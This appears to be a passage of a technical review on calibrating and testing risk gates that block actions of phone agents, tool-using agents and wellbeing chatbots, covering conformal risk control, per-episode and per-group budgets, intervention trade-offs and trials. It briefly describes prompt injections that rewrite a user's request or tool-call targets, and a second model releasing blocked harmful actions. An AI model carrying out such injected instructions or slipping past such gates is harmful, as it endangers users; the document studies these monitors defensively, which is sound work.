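Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected rate of harm within a risk budget $\alpha$. It requires a calibration set, which consists of $n$ labelled cases that the designer did not use to train the risk model. For a blocking gate, each case is a proposed action with its risk score and a label for whether it is harmful. The designer proceeds as follows:

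1. Pick a threshold and count the harmful actions in the calibration set that would pass it.
2. Add 1 to the count and divide by $n+1$.
3. Repeat this for other thresholds, and keep the loosest one for which the result is at most $\alpha$.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply the rule to agents that operate a phone, and write it as

$$\hat\tau = \sup\left\{\tau : \frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i\,\mathbb{1}\{s_i \le \tau\} + 1\right) \le \alpha\right\}$$

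Here $\ell_i$ is 1 if action $i$ is harmful and 0 if not, and $s_i$ is its risk score. With 199 cases and a budget of 5%, the gate may allow up to nine harmful actions, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. If the tenth-lowest score among the harmful actions is 0.14, the threshold has to be just below 0.14. For a budget of 1%, the designer needs at least 99 cases, because even a threshold that allows no harmful actions gives $1/(n+1)$. With fewer cases, no threshold qualifies and the gate has to block everything.

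The rule works because of what the operator could do if the next case and its label were already known. The operator would then have 200 labeled cases and could pick the loosest threshold that allows at most ten harmful actions among them. If every ordering of the cases is equally likely, the next case is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance that its action is harmful and allowed is at most 5%. Because the operator doesn't know the next label, the rule adds 1 to the count, as if the next action were harmful and passed the gate. The resulting threshold is equally strict or stricter, and a stricter gate never allows more harmful actions, so the chance stays at or below 5%.

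The guarantee holds even if the risk score is not calibrated. If a model's scores are all five times too low, the harmful actions in the calibration set also have low scores, and the threshold drops accordingly. The guarantee also holds if the score ranks actions badly, but the gate then has to block many harmless actions to keep out the harmful ones.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the true rate for a particular set can be higher. With 199 cases, no tied scores and enough harmful actions for the budget to matter, the true rate exceeds 5% for 46% of calibration sets and 7% for about 10% of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar variation when they set a budget of 10% for the share of polyp pixels that a medical image model misses and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%,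 with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so nearly half of the splits probably exceeded the budget.

### CORA: a calibrated gate for phone agents

In CORA, one model scores each tap, swipe or text entry that the agent proposes. The gate executes the actions that pass the threshold. For the others, a second model, the Diagnostician, selects whether to ask the user to confirm, have the agent reconsider, or abort.

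With a budget of 5% and 1,075 cases, the rule set a threshold of 0.952. The gate executed 90% of the proposed actions, and 2.4% of all proposals were both harmful and executed. Fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 also stayed within the budget, with harm rates of 0.6% to 1.9%, so the calibrated threshold was no safer than a guessed one, though it allowed slightly more actions.

Calibration was more useful when the scores changed. CORA normally freezes the user's original request so that text on the screen cannot replace it. When Feng and colleagues removed this protection, a fixed threshold of 0.7 gave a harm rate of 5.6%, above the budget. The calibration rule lowered the threshold to 0.378, which gave a rate of 4.2%. Feng and colleagues call the 1,075 cases a held-out calibration pool, so it is unclear whether they measured these rates on the same cases they used to set the threshold.

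Their test of the Diagnostician suggests that the guarantee does not cover what happens after the gate blocks an action. At the same threshold of 0.952, they report a harm rate of 5.7%, with 93% of actions executed. This is probably because the test also counts blocked actions that the Diagnostician later released. If so, and if both tests used the same proposals, 35 of the 36 released actions were harmful. A dialogue system has the same weakness if a second model can overrule the gate.

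The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases. If some apps become more common on users' phones, CORA can give more weight to the calibration cases from those apps. Feng and colleagues do not claim the exact guarantee for this weighted version.

### Learn then Test

An operator uses one threshold, drawn from one calibration set, and may want assurance about that threshold instead of an average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a guarantee with a stated confidence. If $R(\hat\tau)$ is the true harm rate at the chosen threshold, then

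$$P\bigl(R(\hat\tau) \le \alpha\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, such as 5%. The method starts by assuming that a threshold's harm rate is above the budget. It drops this assumption only if the calibration results would then be very unlikely. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent cases would be $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. So 299 cases without harm support the claim "below 1%" with 95% confidence. If one of the cases is harmful, an exact binomial test requires 473.

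| | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| What stays within the budget | The average rate over possible calibration sets | The rate at the chosen threshold, for at least 95% of calibration sets |
| Fewest cases for a 1% budget | 99 | 299 |
| Harmful actions allowed with 199 cases and a 5% budget | 9 | 4 |

For rare but serious harms, the extra cases are usually worth collecting, because an operator whose calibration set happens to be unrepresentative is not helped by other operators having better ones.

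Testing many thresholds on the same cases would bring back the problem with searches, so Angelopoulos and colleagues correct for it. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, which takes 597 cases without harm. Fixed-sequence testing needs fewer cases. The designer orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration results, usually from strictest to loosest, and tests them in that order, each at the full 5%. The designer stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

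### Harm among the allowed actions

CORA's formula divides harmful executed actions by all proposed actions, including blocked ones. Feng and colleagues write that a 1% budget keeps harm to 1% of autonomous actions, but that rate excludes blocked actions. If the gate allows only a tenth of proposed actions, a 1% harm rate among proposed actions can mean a 10% rate among allowed ones.

The difference can be large. In the earlier calibration example, the 400 lowest-scoring replies out of 1,000 included 48 harmful ones. With a budget of 5%, the rule allows all 400, since (48 + 1)/1,001 is about 4.9%, although 12% of them are harmful. The difference was smaller for CORA because it executed about 80% of the steps on its benchmark of harmful tasks. Of all steps, 4.4% were harmful and executed, while 5.3% of the executed steps were harmful.

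The rate over all turns measures how much harm the interventions do in total, while the rate among allowed actions shows how far a user can trust a suggestion she receives. An operator who publishes a budget should state which rate it limits.

The rate of harm among allowed actions is harder to control because a stricter gate can raise it, for example from 2 harmful actions in 40 to 2 in 20. Conformal risk control assumes that a stricter gate never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the budget. Learn then Test does not need the assumption, so it can limit the rate among allowed actions directly.

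A wellbeing chatbot violates the condition if the operator counts the harm done by the null action or the fallback. When the gate stops the chatbot from asking directly about safety, the chatbot may only listen, so a stricter gate can increase the total harm. The usual fix replaces each case's loss at a given threshold with its worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the rule useless. Suppose the strictest gate always listens and listening harms 12% of users, as in the first example. With the fix, every threshold has a loss of at least 12%, so none meets a budget of 5%, even if a looser gate harms only 3% of users. Learn then Test could still certify the looser gate if the designer starts the sequence at a threshold likely to pass.

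Two recent papers look for less drastic alternatives to this repair. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares it with adjusting only the average loss. This alternative inflates the loss less, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original guarantee follows from a more general property, stability, which means roughly that adding one case to the calibration set barely changes the resulting loss. A designer would have to show that a particular gate is stable in this sense.

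### Harm per conversation: G-CARB

A 1% chance of harm per turn becomes about a 39% chance of at least one harm over a conversation of 50 independent turns. Turns from the same conversation resemble one another, so 1,000 turns from 20 conversations provide much less evidence than 1,000 turns from separate conversations.

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, therefore treat each whole episode as one calibration example. For each logged episode and each threshold, they replay the agent's actions up to the first one that scores above the threshold, where the gate would stop the agent. The episode's loss is 1 if harm occurred before that point and 0 if not. They then apply the conformal rule, with $n$ as the number of episodes. They tested the method only on tool-using agents, which carry out tasks such as reading files and sending emails.

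They prove that two obstacles can prevent a gate from limiting harm per episode. One is calibrating the gate on harm per action instead of per episode. A chatbot that gave every user one harmful reply in 20 turns would stay within a budget of 5% per turn while harming every user. In the experiment, a gate calibrated on the rate per action kept that rate within its budget. But at three of the four budgets shown, harm occurred in as many episodes as with no gate, 13.3% for one language model and 22.5% for the other.

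The other obstacle is missing context. Suppose users ask a chatbot for help with a farewell letter, and 20% have said earlier in the conversation that they want to die. The rest are leaving a job. A gate that reads only the latest message gives both groups the same score, so it must allow both at the same rate. If helping the first group is harmful and the budget permits harm in 5% of these conversations, the gate can allow at most a quarter of the requests. It therefore refuses at least 75% of the people who are only leaving a job. A larger calibration set would not help, because the risk model would still lack the information that separates the groups.

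Yu and colleagues tested their gates on 984 episodes for each of two language models, randomly splitting the episodes into equal calibration and test halves 200 times. On average, the gates calibrated per episode stayed within their budgets, but at the strictest budgets they stopped almost every episode, especially for one of the models.

The full G-CARB method also traces how private data moves from one action to the next and passes only the connected records to the risk model. At budgets of 5% and 10%, this roughly halved the number of records, and the agents completed more tasks than with the full history. A random selection of the same size did about as well, so the gain probably came from the shorter input. The risk model adds points for each private or suspicious record in its input, which makes long histories look dangerous. In constructed examples, tracing the data did help the gate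 avoid stopping harmless work.

The replay procedure is difficult to transfer to dialogue. It is valid only if the gate does nothing until it permanently stops the agent. A wellbeing gate usually replaces the blocked action with another and lets the conversation continue. The user's next message then depends on the replacement, and old logs can't show what that message would have been. Yu and colleagues note that a gate which gives warnings or allows retries needs data collected with that gate in place.

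A chatbot operator could collect such data by starting with the strictest threshold, labelling a fixed number of conversations, and loosening the threshold only if it passes, as in fixed-sequence testing. To show with 95% confidence that harm occurs in at most 1% of conversations, each threshold would need at least 299 conversations without harm. During each test, users would be talking with a chatbot whose threshold had not yet passed.

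### Separate budgets for rare groups

A calibrated budget can be met while a small group suffers most of the harm, as can a budget for average cost in training. If the group makes up a share $p$ of the cases, an overall budget of $\alpha$ allows a harm rate of up to $\alpha/p$ within the group.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents' tool calls, not in dialogue. A command to send an email has several fields, and hidden instructions on a web page can alter any of them. An altered recipient is usually much worse than an altered sentence in the message. Fields that set a target, such as a recipient or a payment account, made up about 12% of all fields, so an overall limit of 1% could allow violations in about 8% of them. In one test, a gate with an overall limit of 10% averaged a violation rate of only 2.9% but allowed every attacked target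 field.

Their remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold, with its own budget, for each role that a field can play. At a budget of 1% for target fields, violations stayed between 0% and 0.3% across six language models. Methods with a single threshold either exceeded the budget, by as much as 20 percentage points, or in the worst case lost nearly all usefulness. But the gate with separate thresholds scored only 9% to 15% for usefulness, while some single-threshold methods that exceeded the budget reached 43%. These figures come from a risk score with access to the attacker's text, which no operator would have.

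Each group needs enough calibration cases, because its smallest possible budget is $1/(n_r+1)$, where $n_r$ is the number of those cases. Target fields had 145 to 531 cases, so their smallest budget was 0.2% to 0.7%. Credentials such as passwords had at most 22 cases per split, and their smallest budget averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues merge such rare roles into a larger high-risk group. This makes a guarantee possible, but only for the merged group as a whole, so a role within it can still have a higher rate than the group average.

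In dialogue, the groups could be types of intervention or types of user, if the system can identify the group when it acts. Suppose an operator wants a triggering gate to miss at most 5% of users in danger. The calibration set must consist of users in danger, and with 199 of them the gate can miss at most nine. If about 0.15% of users are in danger, as OpenAI's estimate suggests, finding 199 by random sampling would require sampling about 133,000 users. Collecting them with the existing detector would be easier, but that sample would leave out the users the detector misses, so the measured miss rate would be too low.

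### When no threshold can meet the budget

Some systems produce so many errors that a gate can stay within the budget only by blocking a large share of their output. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. If a share $\mu$ of the outputs is wrong and at most a share $\alpha$ of the released outputs may be, then

$$\text{share blocked} \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

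For example, suppose that 20% of a chatbot's drafts are harmful, and at most 1% of the replies it sends are allowed to be harmful. Out of every 100 drafts, a perfect gate can send the 80 harmless ones and, on average, 0.8 harmful ones. It therefore blocks at least 19.2% of drafts, and the chatbot uses its fallback in about one turn in five. A designer can calculate this minimum before building a gate, using only a labelled sample of drafts. If the minimum is too high, the designer has to improve the chatbot, because no choice of threshold can reduce it.

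Real gates block more than the minimum because their scores rank the outputs imperfectly. Better scores reduce the excess blocking. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found this in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* when they trained a reasoning model to be more confident in steps that lead to correct answers.

Kotte tested how often a guarantee is possible on tasks such as extracting names, answering questions and classifying text, but not on dialogue. At strict error targets, Kotte could certify 51, 72 and 80 of 716 configurations with three different statistical tests, or about one in nine at best. The main obstacle was the models' high error rates, which averaged 46% for extracting names and 62% for answering questions. Even when the target allowed 40% errors, Kotte could certify only 28% of the configurations for extracting names and 13% of those for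 answering questions.

A threshold that fails to get a certificate may still be safe. In Kotte's tests, thresholds chosen by rules of thumb exceeded their error targets in only 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. Without a guarantee, though, an operator cannot tell whether a particular chatbot's threshold will exceed its target.

A certificate is also of little use for a different population. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. Errors still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A chatbot calibrated on adults in a campus survey could fail in the same way with teenagers at night. Changes to the chatbot's policy can also invalidate the threshold, even if the users stay the same.

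## Testing whether the gate does more good than harm

A certified threshold limits how often a gate lets harm through, but users may still do worse with the gate than without it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this effect in task agents, programs that answer questions or carry out chores step by step. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from an agent's steps so far whether it would fail. On new tasks, the critic's AUROC was 0.94. When the critic estimated a probability of failure above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

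On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly on its own and at most 38.5% with the critic, a drop of about 26 points. Qwen-3-8B and GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 7 points. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to succeed. Undoing one action often made an agent abandon a correct answer and search needlessly, which set off more interventions.

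### The break-even failure rate

An intervention can rescue a task that would have failed or disrupt one that would have succeeded. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without the intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that it rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it disrupts. The success rate then changes by

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

This is positive when $p\,r + p\,d > d$, so intervening helps only if

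$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

An intervention that rescues 20% of failures ($r$) and disrupts 20% of successes ($d$) helps only agents that fail more than half the time. A better critic can raise $r$ and lower $d$, but both also depend on how the agent reacts to an interruption. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a critic that intervened only in tasks bound to fail would have raised success on HotPotQA by just 4 to 8 points.

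In a pilot of the test on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time without the critic. The intervention rescued 12% of the failures and disrupted 56% of the successes, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The actual rate was higher, so the formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. On all 202 tasks, the best of four versions of the intervention raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Across the three agents, nine of the twelve combinations of agent and version raised the success rate and three lowered it slightly.

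The pilot was too small to estimate the break-even rate precisely. Its figures are consistent with three runs of each task and 16 successes in total, nine of which the intervention disrupted. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be from 30% to 80%, which puts the break-even rate between 71% and 87%. An operator whose agent failed 80% of the time could not tell from such a pilot whether to intervene.

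Chance also inflates both $r$ and $d$, because a language model can fail a task on one run and succeed on another. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that Qwen's success on HotPotQA would rise from 57% to 68% if someone ran each question twice and kept the better result. If those were ordinary runs, about 11% of the questions failed once and then succeeded without any help. An intervention with no effect would therefore seem to rescue 11/43, or 26%, of failures and disrupt 11/57, or 19%, of successes. The formula correctly shows no gain, but a designer who looked only at the 26% would think the intervention worked.

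### What changes in a conversation

To apply this test to a chatbot, the designer first has to define failure. A task agent fails if it doesn't find the answer, but a conversation can go badly in several ways, some of which appear days later. For the wellbeing chatbot, failure could again mean that the user leaves in greater distress or danger.

Rescues and disruptions also differ in importance. If rescuing a conversation does $G$ units of good and disrupting one does $L$ units of harm, the condition becomes

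$$p > \frac{d\,L}{r\,G + d\,L}$$

If $G = 19$ and $L = 1$, the break-even failure rate for the ALFWorld rates falls from 82% to about 20%. For the detector in the earlier example of 10,000 users, $r$ is 0.90 and $d$ is 0.02 if every true alarm helps the user and every false one annoys them. With the same $G$ and $L$, the break-even rate is then 0.12%, well below the 0.5% of users who need help. But if the check-in helps only a fifth of the users it reaches, $r$ drops to 0.18 and the break-even rate rises to 0.58%, which is above 0.5%, so the gate does more harm than good.

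A person cannot have the same conversation twice, once with the gate and once without it. Researchers can randomly assign people to the two versions, but this measures only the overall difference, $p\,r - (1-p)\,d$. If 10% of conversations go badly in both groups, the gate may have done nothing, or it may have rescued as many users as it disrupted. Comparing the groups within each type of user can reveal some of these opposing effects.

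Some problems also resolve themselves. In *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), agents that operated computers and websites recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without help. A distressed user may likewise feel better after talking for a while, so an alarm can correctly detect her distress and still lead to an unnecessary intervention. The label should record whether she would be worse off without the intervention, but annotators cannot read that directly from a transcript.

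The rates may not carry over to other settings either. The review *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) does not assume that they do, and Vasudev and colleagues warn against estimating them on one kind of task and using them for another.

### Misses, false alarms and the harm curve

Accuracy is a poor measure of a gate when few users need help. In the example with 50 users in need, the detector is right in about 98% of conversations, but a chatbot that never intervened would be right in 99.5%. An evaluator should instead report the miss rate, here 10% of users in need, and the false-alarm rate, here 2% of the others. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, also recommends counting false interventions per hour. If the average conversation lasted 15 minutes, 199 false alarms in 10,000 conversations would mean one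 every 12 or 13 hours of conversation.

For a blocking gate, a curve can plot the harm rate among allowed actions against the share of turns allowed. The earlier calibration example had 1,000 draft replies in four groups, and loosening the gate's limit admits one group after another. The last column adds harm from the fallback on blocked turns, assuming the fallback harms 15% of users.

| Share of turns allowed | Harm among allowed replies | Harm over all turns |
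|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 15.0% |
| 40% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| 70% | 18.0% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 30.4% | 28.9% |
| 100% | 36.2% | 36.2% |

A random gate would allow replies with a harm rate of about 36% at any setting, so the risk score clearly separates safer replies from riskier ones. But the gate's best setting is only 1.2 points better than using the fallback on every turn, which the curve for allowed replies alone would not show.

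### Net benefit

Suppose one gate misses fewer users and another raises fewer false alarms. To compare them, an evaluator has to decide how many false alarms are worth one true alarm. Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure for this in medicine, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For $N$ conversations with $TP$ true alarms and $FP$ false ones,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

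Here $t$ is the lowest probability of need at which intervening is worthwhile. At a threshold of 5%, 19 false alarms cancel one true alarm, so the 199 false alarms in the example cancel about 10.5 of the 45 true ones. The gate is therefore worth as much as one that found 34.5 users in need with no false alarms. Multiplying this number by the benefit of 19 gives the 656 units calculated earlier.

People disagree about $t$, so the evaluator repeats the calculation over a range of values and compares the gate with intervening for everyone and for nobody. This table gives net benefit in true alarms per 10,000 conversations.

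| Threshold $t$ | Gate | Intervene for everyone | Intervene for nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43.0 | −50.5 | 0 |
| 5% | 34.5 | −474 | 0 |
| 10% | 22.9 | −1,056 | 0 |
| 20% | −4.8 | −2,438 | 0 |

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable thresholds. Here the gate has the highest net benefit for $t$ between 1% and 10%. Someone who would set $t$ at 20% needs a stricter detector or no gate.

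Unlike AUROC, net benefit is also affected by poor calibration. Vickers and colleagues point out that if a model divided every risk estimate by ten, a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and might decline a biopsy.

Choosing $t$ requires an assumption about how well the intervention works, and net benefit does not test that assumption. If a check-in helps only a fifth of the users it reaches, its average benefit falls from 19 to 3.8 and the proper threshold rises from 5% to 21%. The same 45 true and 199 false alarms then have a net benefit of about −7, but an evaluator who kept the 5% threshold would still report 34.5.

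### When to speak and what to say

A chatbot's help can be good even when its timing is bad, and vice versa. Tang and colleagues recommend scoring replies twice, once at moments annotators marked as suitable and once at moments the gate picks. This would have helped interpret PRISM's good overall score, which probably came from better proposals rather than from staying silent at the right times.

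A researcher can isolate the effect of timing by changing only the rule that triggers the intervention. Vasudev and colleagues did this for Qwen on HotPotQA.

| Rule for undoing an action | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At random, about as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Critic, threshold 0.6 | 51.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| Critic, threshold 0.7 | 54.0% |

Intervening at random lowered the score by 8 points. At the same threshold as in the main experiment, using the critic to choose when to intervene recovered only 2 of those points. A simple rule against intervening in the early steps did about as well as the critic at its best threshold.

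Labels for when an assistant should speak are uncertain. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant for group discussions at 3,244 points, half labelled for speaking and half for silence. Judging by the reported figures, the assistant with GPT-5.4 stayed silent at about 28% of the points labelled for speaking. A language-model judge accepted 83.5% of these silences, often because the participants were already solving the problem. Counting only the silences the judge rejected lowers the miss rate to 4.7%.

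But the judge was also lenient towards replies at moments labelled for silence, accepting 65% of those from an ordinary chatbot that replied at every turn. The low miss rate may therefore reflect the judge's leniency as much as the assistant's performance. The comparison also lacks an ordinary chatbot that could stay silent.

*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) similarly concludes, from a small study of agent runs, that people disagree about when to intervene. A fair test can allow for this by accepting an intervention at any turn within a window. Tang and colleagues propose such a window for each event and give credit for only one alert in it, so repeated alerts don't raise a gate's score.

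### Four settings for a test

| Setting | Does the user react to the gate? | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | No | Repeating the same check after each change | Cannot show whether the intervention helps |
| Simulated users | Yes, but a model writes the reactions | Comparing gates on the same user | Real people may react differently |
| Clinical audit | No, the conversation is over | Judging whether the replies were acceptable | Clinicians disagree and rarely see outcomes |
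| Trial with people | Yes | Measuring the effect on users | Rare harms require large trials, and some comparisons are unethical |

Heston (2023), in *Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression*, used fixed prompts to test 25 counselling chatbots built on ChatGPT-3.5. One script had nine statements, from losing interest in things to thoughts of self-harm, and Heston sent each statement regardless of the chatbot's previous reply. On average, the chatbots first recommended human support after about four statements and ended the conversation after about eight. Only two gave a suicide hotline, and 22 resumed the conversation when the script returned to milder statements.

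Heston concludes that the chatbots escalated too late. Part of the delay came from the script, which did not mention thoughts of self-harm until the ninth statement. A chatbot that broke off earlier would have been responding to poor sleep or trouble concentrating. The script also could not show whether asking about safety helps, because the simulated user never answered. Fixed prompts are still useful for checking that a gate fires on a clear statement of danger and keeps working after an update.

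### Simulated users and the 2026 audit

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users who respond. It combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan, to create 30 profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. It also scored every reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

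The scores rose as the conversations continued, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, while others got worse gradually, turned bad early, or recovered. The replies to simulated users without a mental-health vulnerability were significantly less concerning. The danger was greatest when ordinary support reinforced the user's problem, such as when a chatbot validated the beliefs of someone with psychosis.

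The rise does not show how quickly ordinary conversations get worse, because the simulated users were told to provoke unsafe replies and may have pushed harder with each turn. Weilnhammer and colleagues confirmed that the user's wording affects the reply. When they replaced the message just before a highly concerning reply with a calmer one, the chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. They also tested the underlying models without the memory, instructions and safety filters of the consumer products. An operator should test the whole product, since its gate may depend on all three.

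Another experiment comes close to testing a gate. Weilnhammer and colleagues took the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 and continued the conversation twice, once with that reply and once with a safer rewrite, a comparison that would be impossible with a real user. The rewrite made the chatbot's next reply less concerning. Scores stayed about 0.4 points lower over the following five turns, with no clear sign of fading.

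The experiment rewrites only replies that the judge rated dangerous, so it measures only one side of the trade-off. To estimate disruption, a designer would also have to rewrite harmless replies, as a gate does when it raises a false alarm, and check whether those conversations get worse. The outcome measures would have to include helpfulness, and preferably the simulated user's condition, since a chatbot can get a low score for concerning behaviour by saying very little.

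Clinicians' ratings moderately supported the automatic scores. In 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the correlation between a clinician and the automatic judge was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two clinicians. The judge was therefore about as good as another clinician, but neither was a precise measure. The clinicians found most of the simulated exchanges plausible, but this does not show that real people would answer a safety question or accept a referral as often as simulated users do.

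### Randomizing each decision

A micro-randomized trial measures how people react to an intervention by randomizing whether to deliver it at every suitable decision, so the same person sometimes gets it and sometimes doesn't. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs, gives the example of an app for people trying to stop smoking. After each survey of the user's urge to smoke, the app sends a prompt or nothing with equal probability, and the researchers check whether the user lapses within the next three hours. The app never sends a prompt while the user is driving.

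The difference between the average outcomes after prompting and after not prompting estimates the prompt's short-term effect. One person can contribute many decisions. In the toothbrushing trial in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), there were two decisions a day about prompting for 70 days, or up to 140 per person. The trial in *Personalizing digital mental health* sent users one of six kinds of coping message or no message each day, then asked them to rate their mood three hours later.

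Such a trial can also test the gate's threshold. Suppose the wellbeing chatbot chooses at random between a soft check-in and listening whenever the risk score is between 0.02 and 0.08. If check-ins leave users slightly worse off when the score is below 0.04 and better off when it is above, the threshold should be near 0.04. This threshold would be based on how users responded rather than on assumed benefits and harms, but only for the outcome that the trial measured.

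Whether a gate appears to help can depend on which outcome is measured. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, studied 25 psychotherapy students who practised with simulated patients. After each session, the tool randomly chose one of four ways to review it, a median of seven times per student. The students rated the most detailed review 1.29 points more useful than the simplest one on a 7-point scale, but they used strong questions less often in the session after it. They also rated only 91 of 171 sessions. If a chatbot relied on users' ratings, those ratings would also be an unreliable guide to what helped, and many would be missing, especially from users who left in distress.

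Short-term effects can also differ from later ones. A check-in may calm a user tonight but make her avoid the chatbot next week. The review *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* recommends measuring later outcomes with ordinary randomized trials, which compare whole programmes. Operators can use both these and micro-randomized trials. *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* plans a four-week trial of the Wysa chatbot with and without timed interventions for people with chronic pain. The researchers will use it to see how often the rules trigger an intervention before they design a 12-week micro-randomized trial.

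Randomization is ethical only when informed people don't know which choice is better for the user. They may not know whether a check-in helps after a vague remark about being tired, but they do know that a user who has described a plan to kill herself needs crisis help, and a trial must not withhold it. The chatbot should always respond when risk is above an upper limit and randomize only below it, just as the smoking app leaves drivers out. Above that limit, researchers can still compare two protective responses, as in the study of short and long crisis messages that Schleider and Morris cite, but they can test the absence of help only with simulated users.

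Even where randomization is acceptable, rare harms are hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of serious harm from 1% to 0.5%, a trial needs about 4,700 independent decisions in each group. Most pilots will therefore measure common outcomes, such as distress or leaving early, and provide little direct evidence about the harm that justified the gate.

### A test plan

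Before testing, the designer should write down the outcome, the weights for different harms, and how much improvement would justify using the gate. The simulated part of the test must then run the same users through several conditions.

| Condition | What it shows when compared with the gate |
|---|---|
| No gate | Whether users do better with the gate |
| Fallback on every turn | Whether selecting actions is better than constant caution |
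| Same intervention at random, equally often | Whether the risk score picks useful moments |

A second run without the gate shows how much outcomes vary by chance. If the gate does no better than the constant fallback, the operator could use the simpler system, provided it is helpful enough to offer.

The outcome judge has to be independent of the gate, which it was not in HRGuard's main test, and the gate should get only information that an operator would have. A good test uses a judge from another developer, hides the experimental condition from it, and has clinicians check a random sample of conversations, including some in which the gate never acted. Changing the models that play the users and score the replies can change the results considerably. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used GPT-5 for both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average concern score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, although it was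 still the lowest they reported.

Results should also be reported separately for each group of users, since the audit found large differences between vulnerabilities and between aims. Each group's results should include the number of users in danger as well as the miss rate, because a rate based on few users is uncertain. If the gate misses none of 20 users in danger, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The designer should also compare results across languages, ages and indirect ways of expressing distress.

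Each threshold in the sweep needs its own set of conversations, and the designer should test the chosen threshold on simulated users not used to choose it. The designer should also be wary of small differences between thresholds. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds for Qwen on HotPotQA, and success ranged from 43% to 54%. The 0.6 setting scored 51% in that sweep but 54.7% in their main experiment, so the apparent advantage of 0.7 may be luck. All six thresholds did worse than no intervention, which scored 57%. When that happens, the designer should change the intervention before spending more time on the threshold.

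## Keeping the gate valid after launch

Tests before launch show how a gate performs with the users, chatbot and policy in place at the time. All three change afterwards, so a threshold can become too loose or too strict even if no one adjusts it.

### Why a threshold decays

A chatbot launched for university staff may reach teenagers a year later, and more of its users may be in danger during exam weeks. If only the mix of users changes, the risk score can stay calibrated while the gate allows more harm, because more actions score just below the limit. If the new users express distress in ways the risk model has not learned, the score becomes inaccurate and the operator has to recalibrate it.

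Users also react to the gate. This is called performative prediction, where a model changes the population it makes predictions about. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of loan applicants who alter their details to win approval without becoming more likely to repay. Similarly, a user who is tired of seeing helpline numbers may avoid the words that trigger them, which lowers her risk score without reducing her risk.

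Replacing one of the models can also change the best threshold, as in the navigation task described earlier. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a model that compares two replies and passes the pair to a fallback model when its confidence is low. On the same pairs, the selected threshold ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 depending only on the fallback model.

A policy that keeps learning changes which actions reach the gate. Suppose the coping exercises that pass the gate do harm 10% of the time and all other actions do harm 2% of the time. At launch, the policy suggests exercises in 10% of turns, so the overall harm rate is 2.8%. If the policy learns to suggest them in 30% of turns, the rate rises to 4.4%, although neither the users nor the gate has changed.

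### What a blocked action hides

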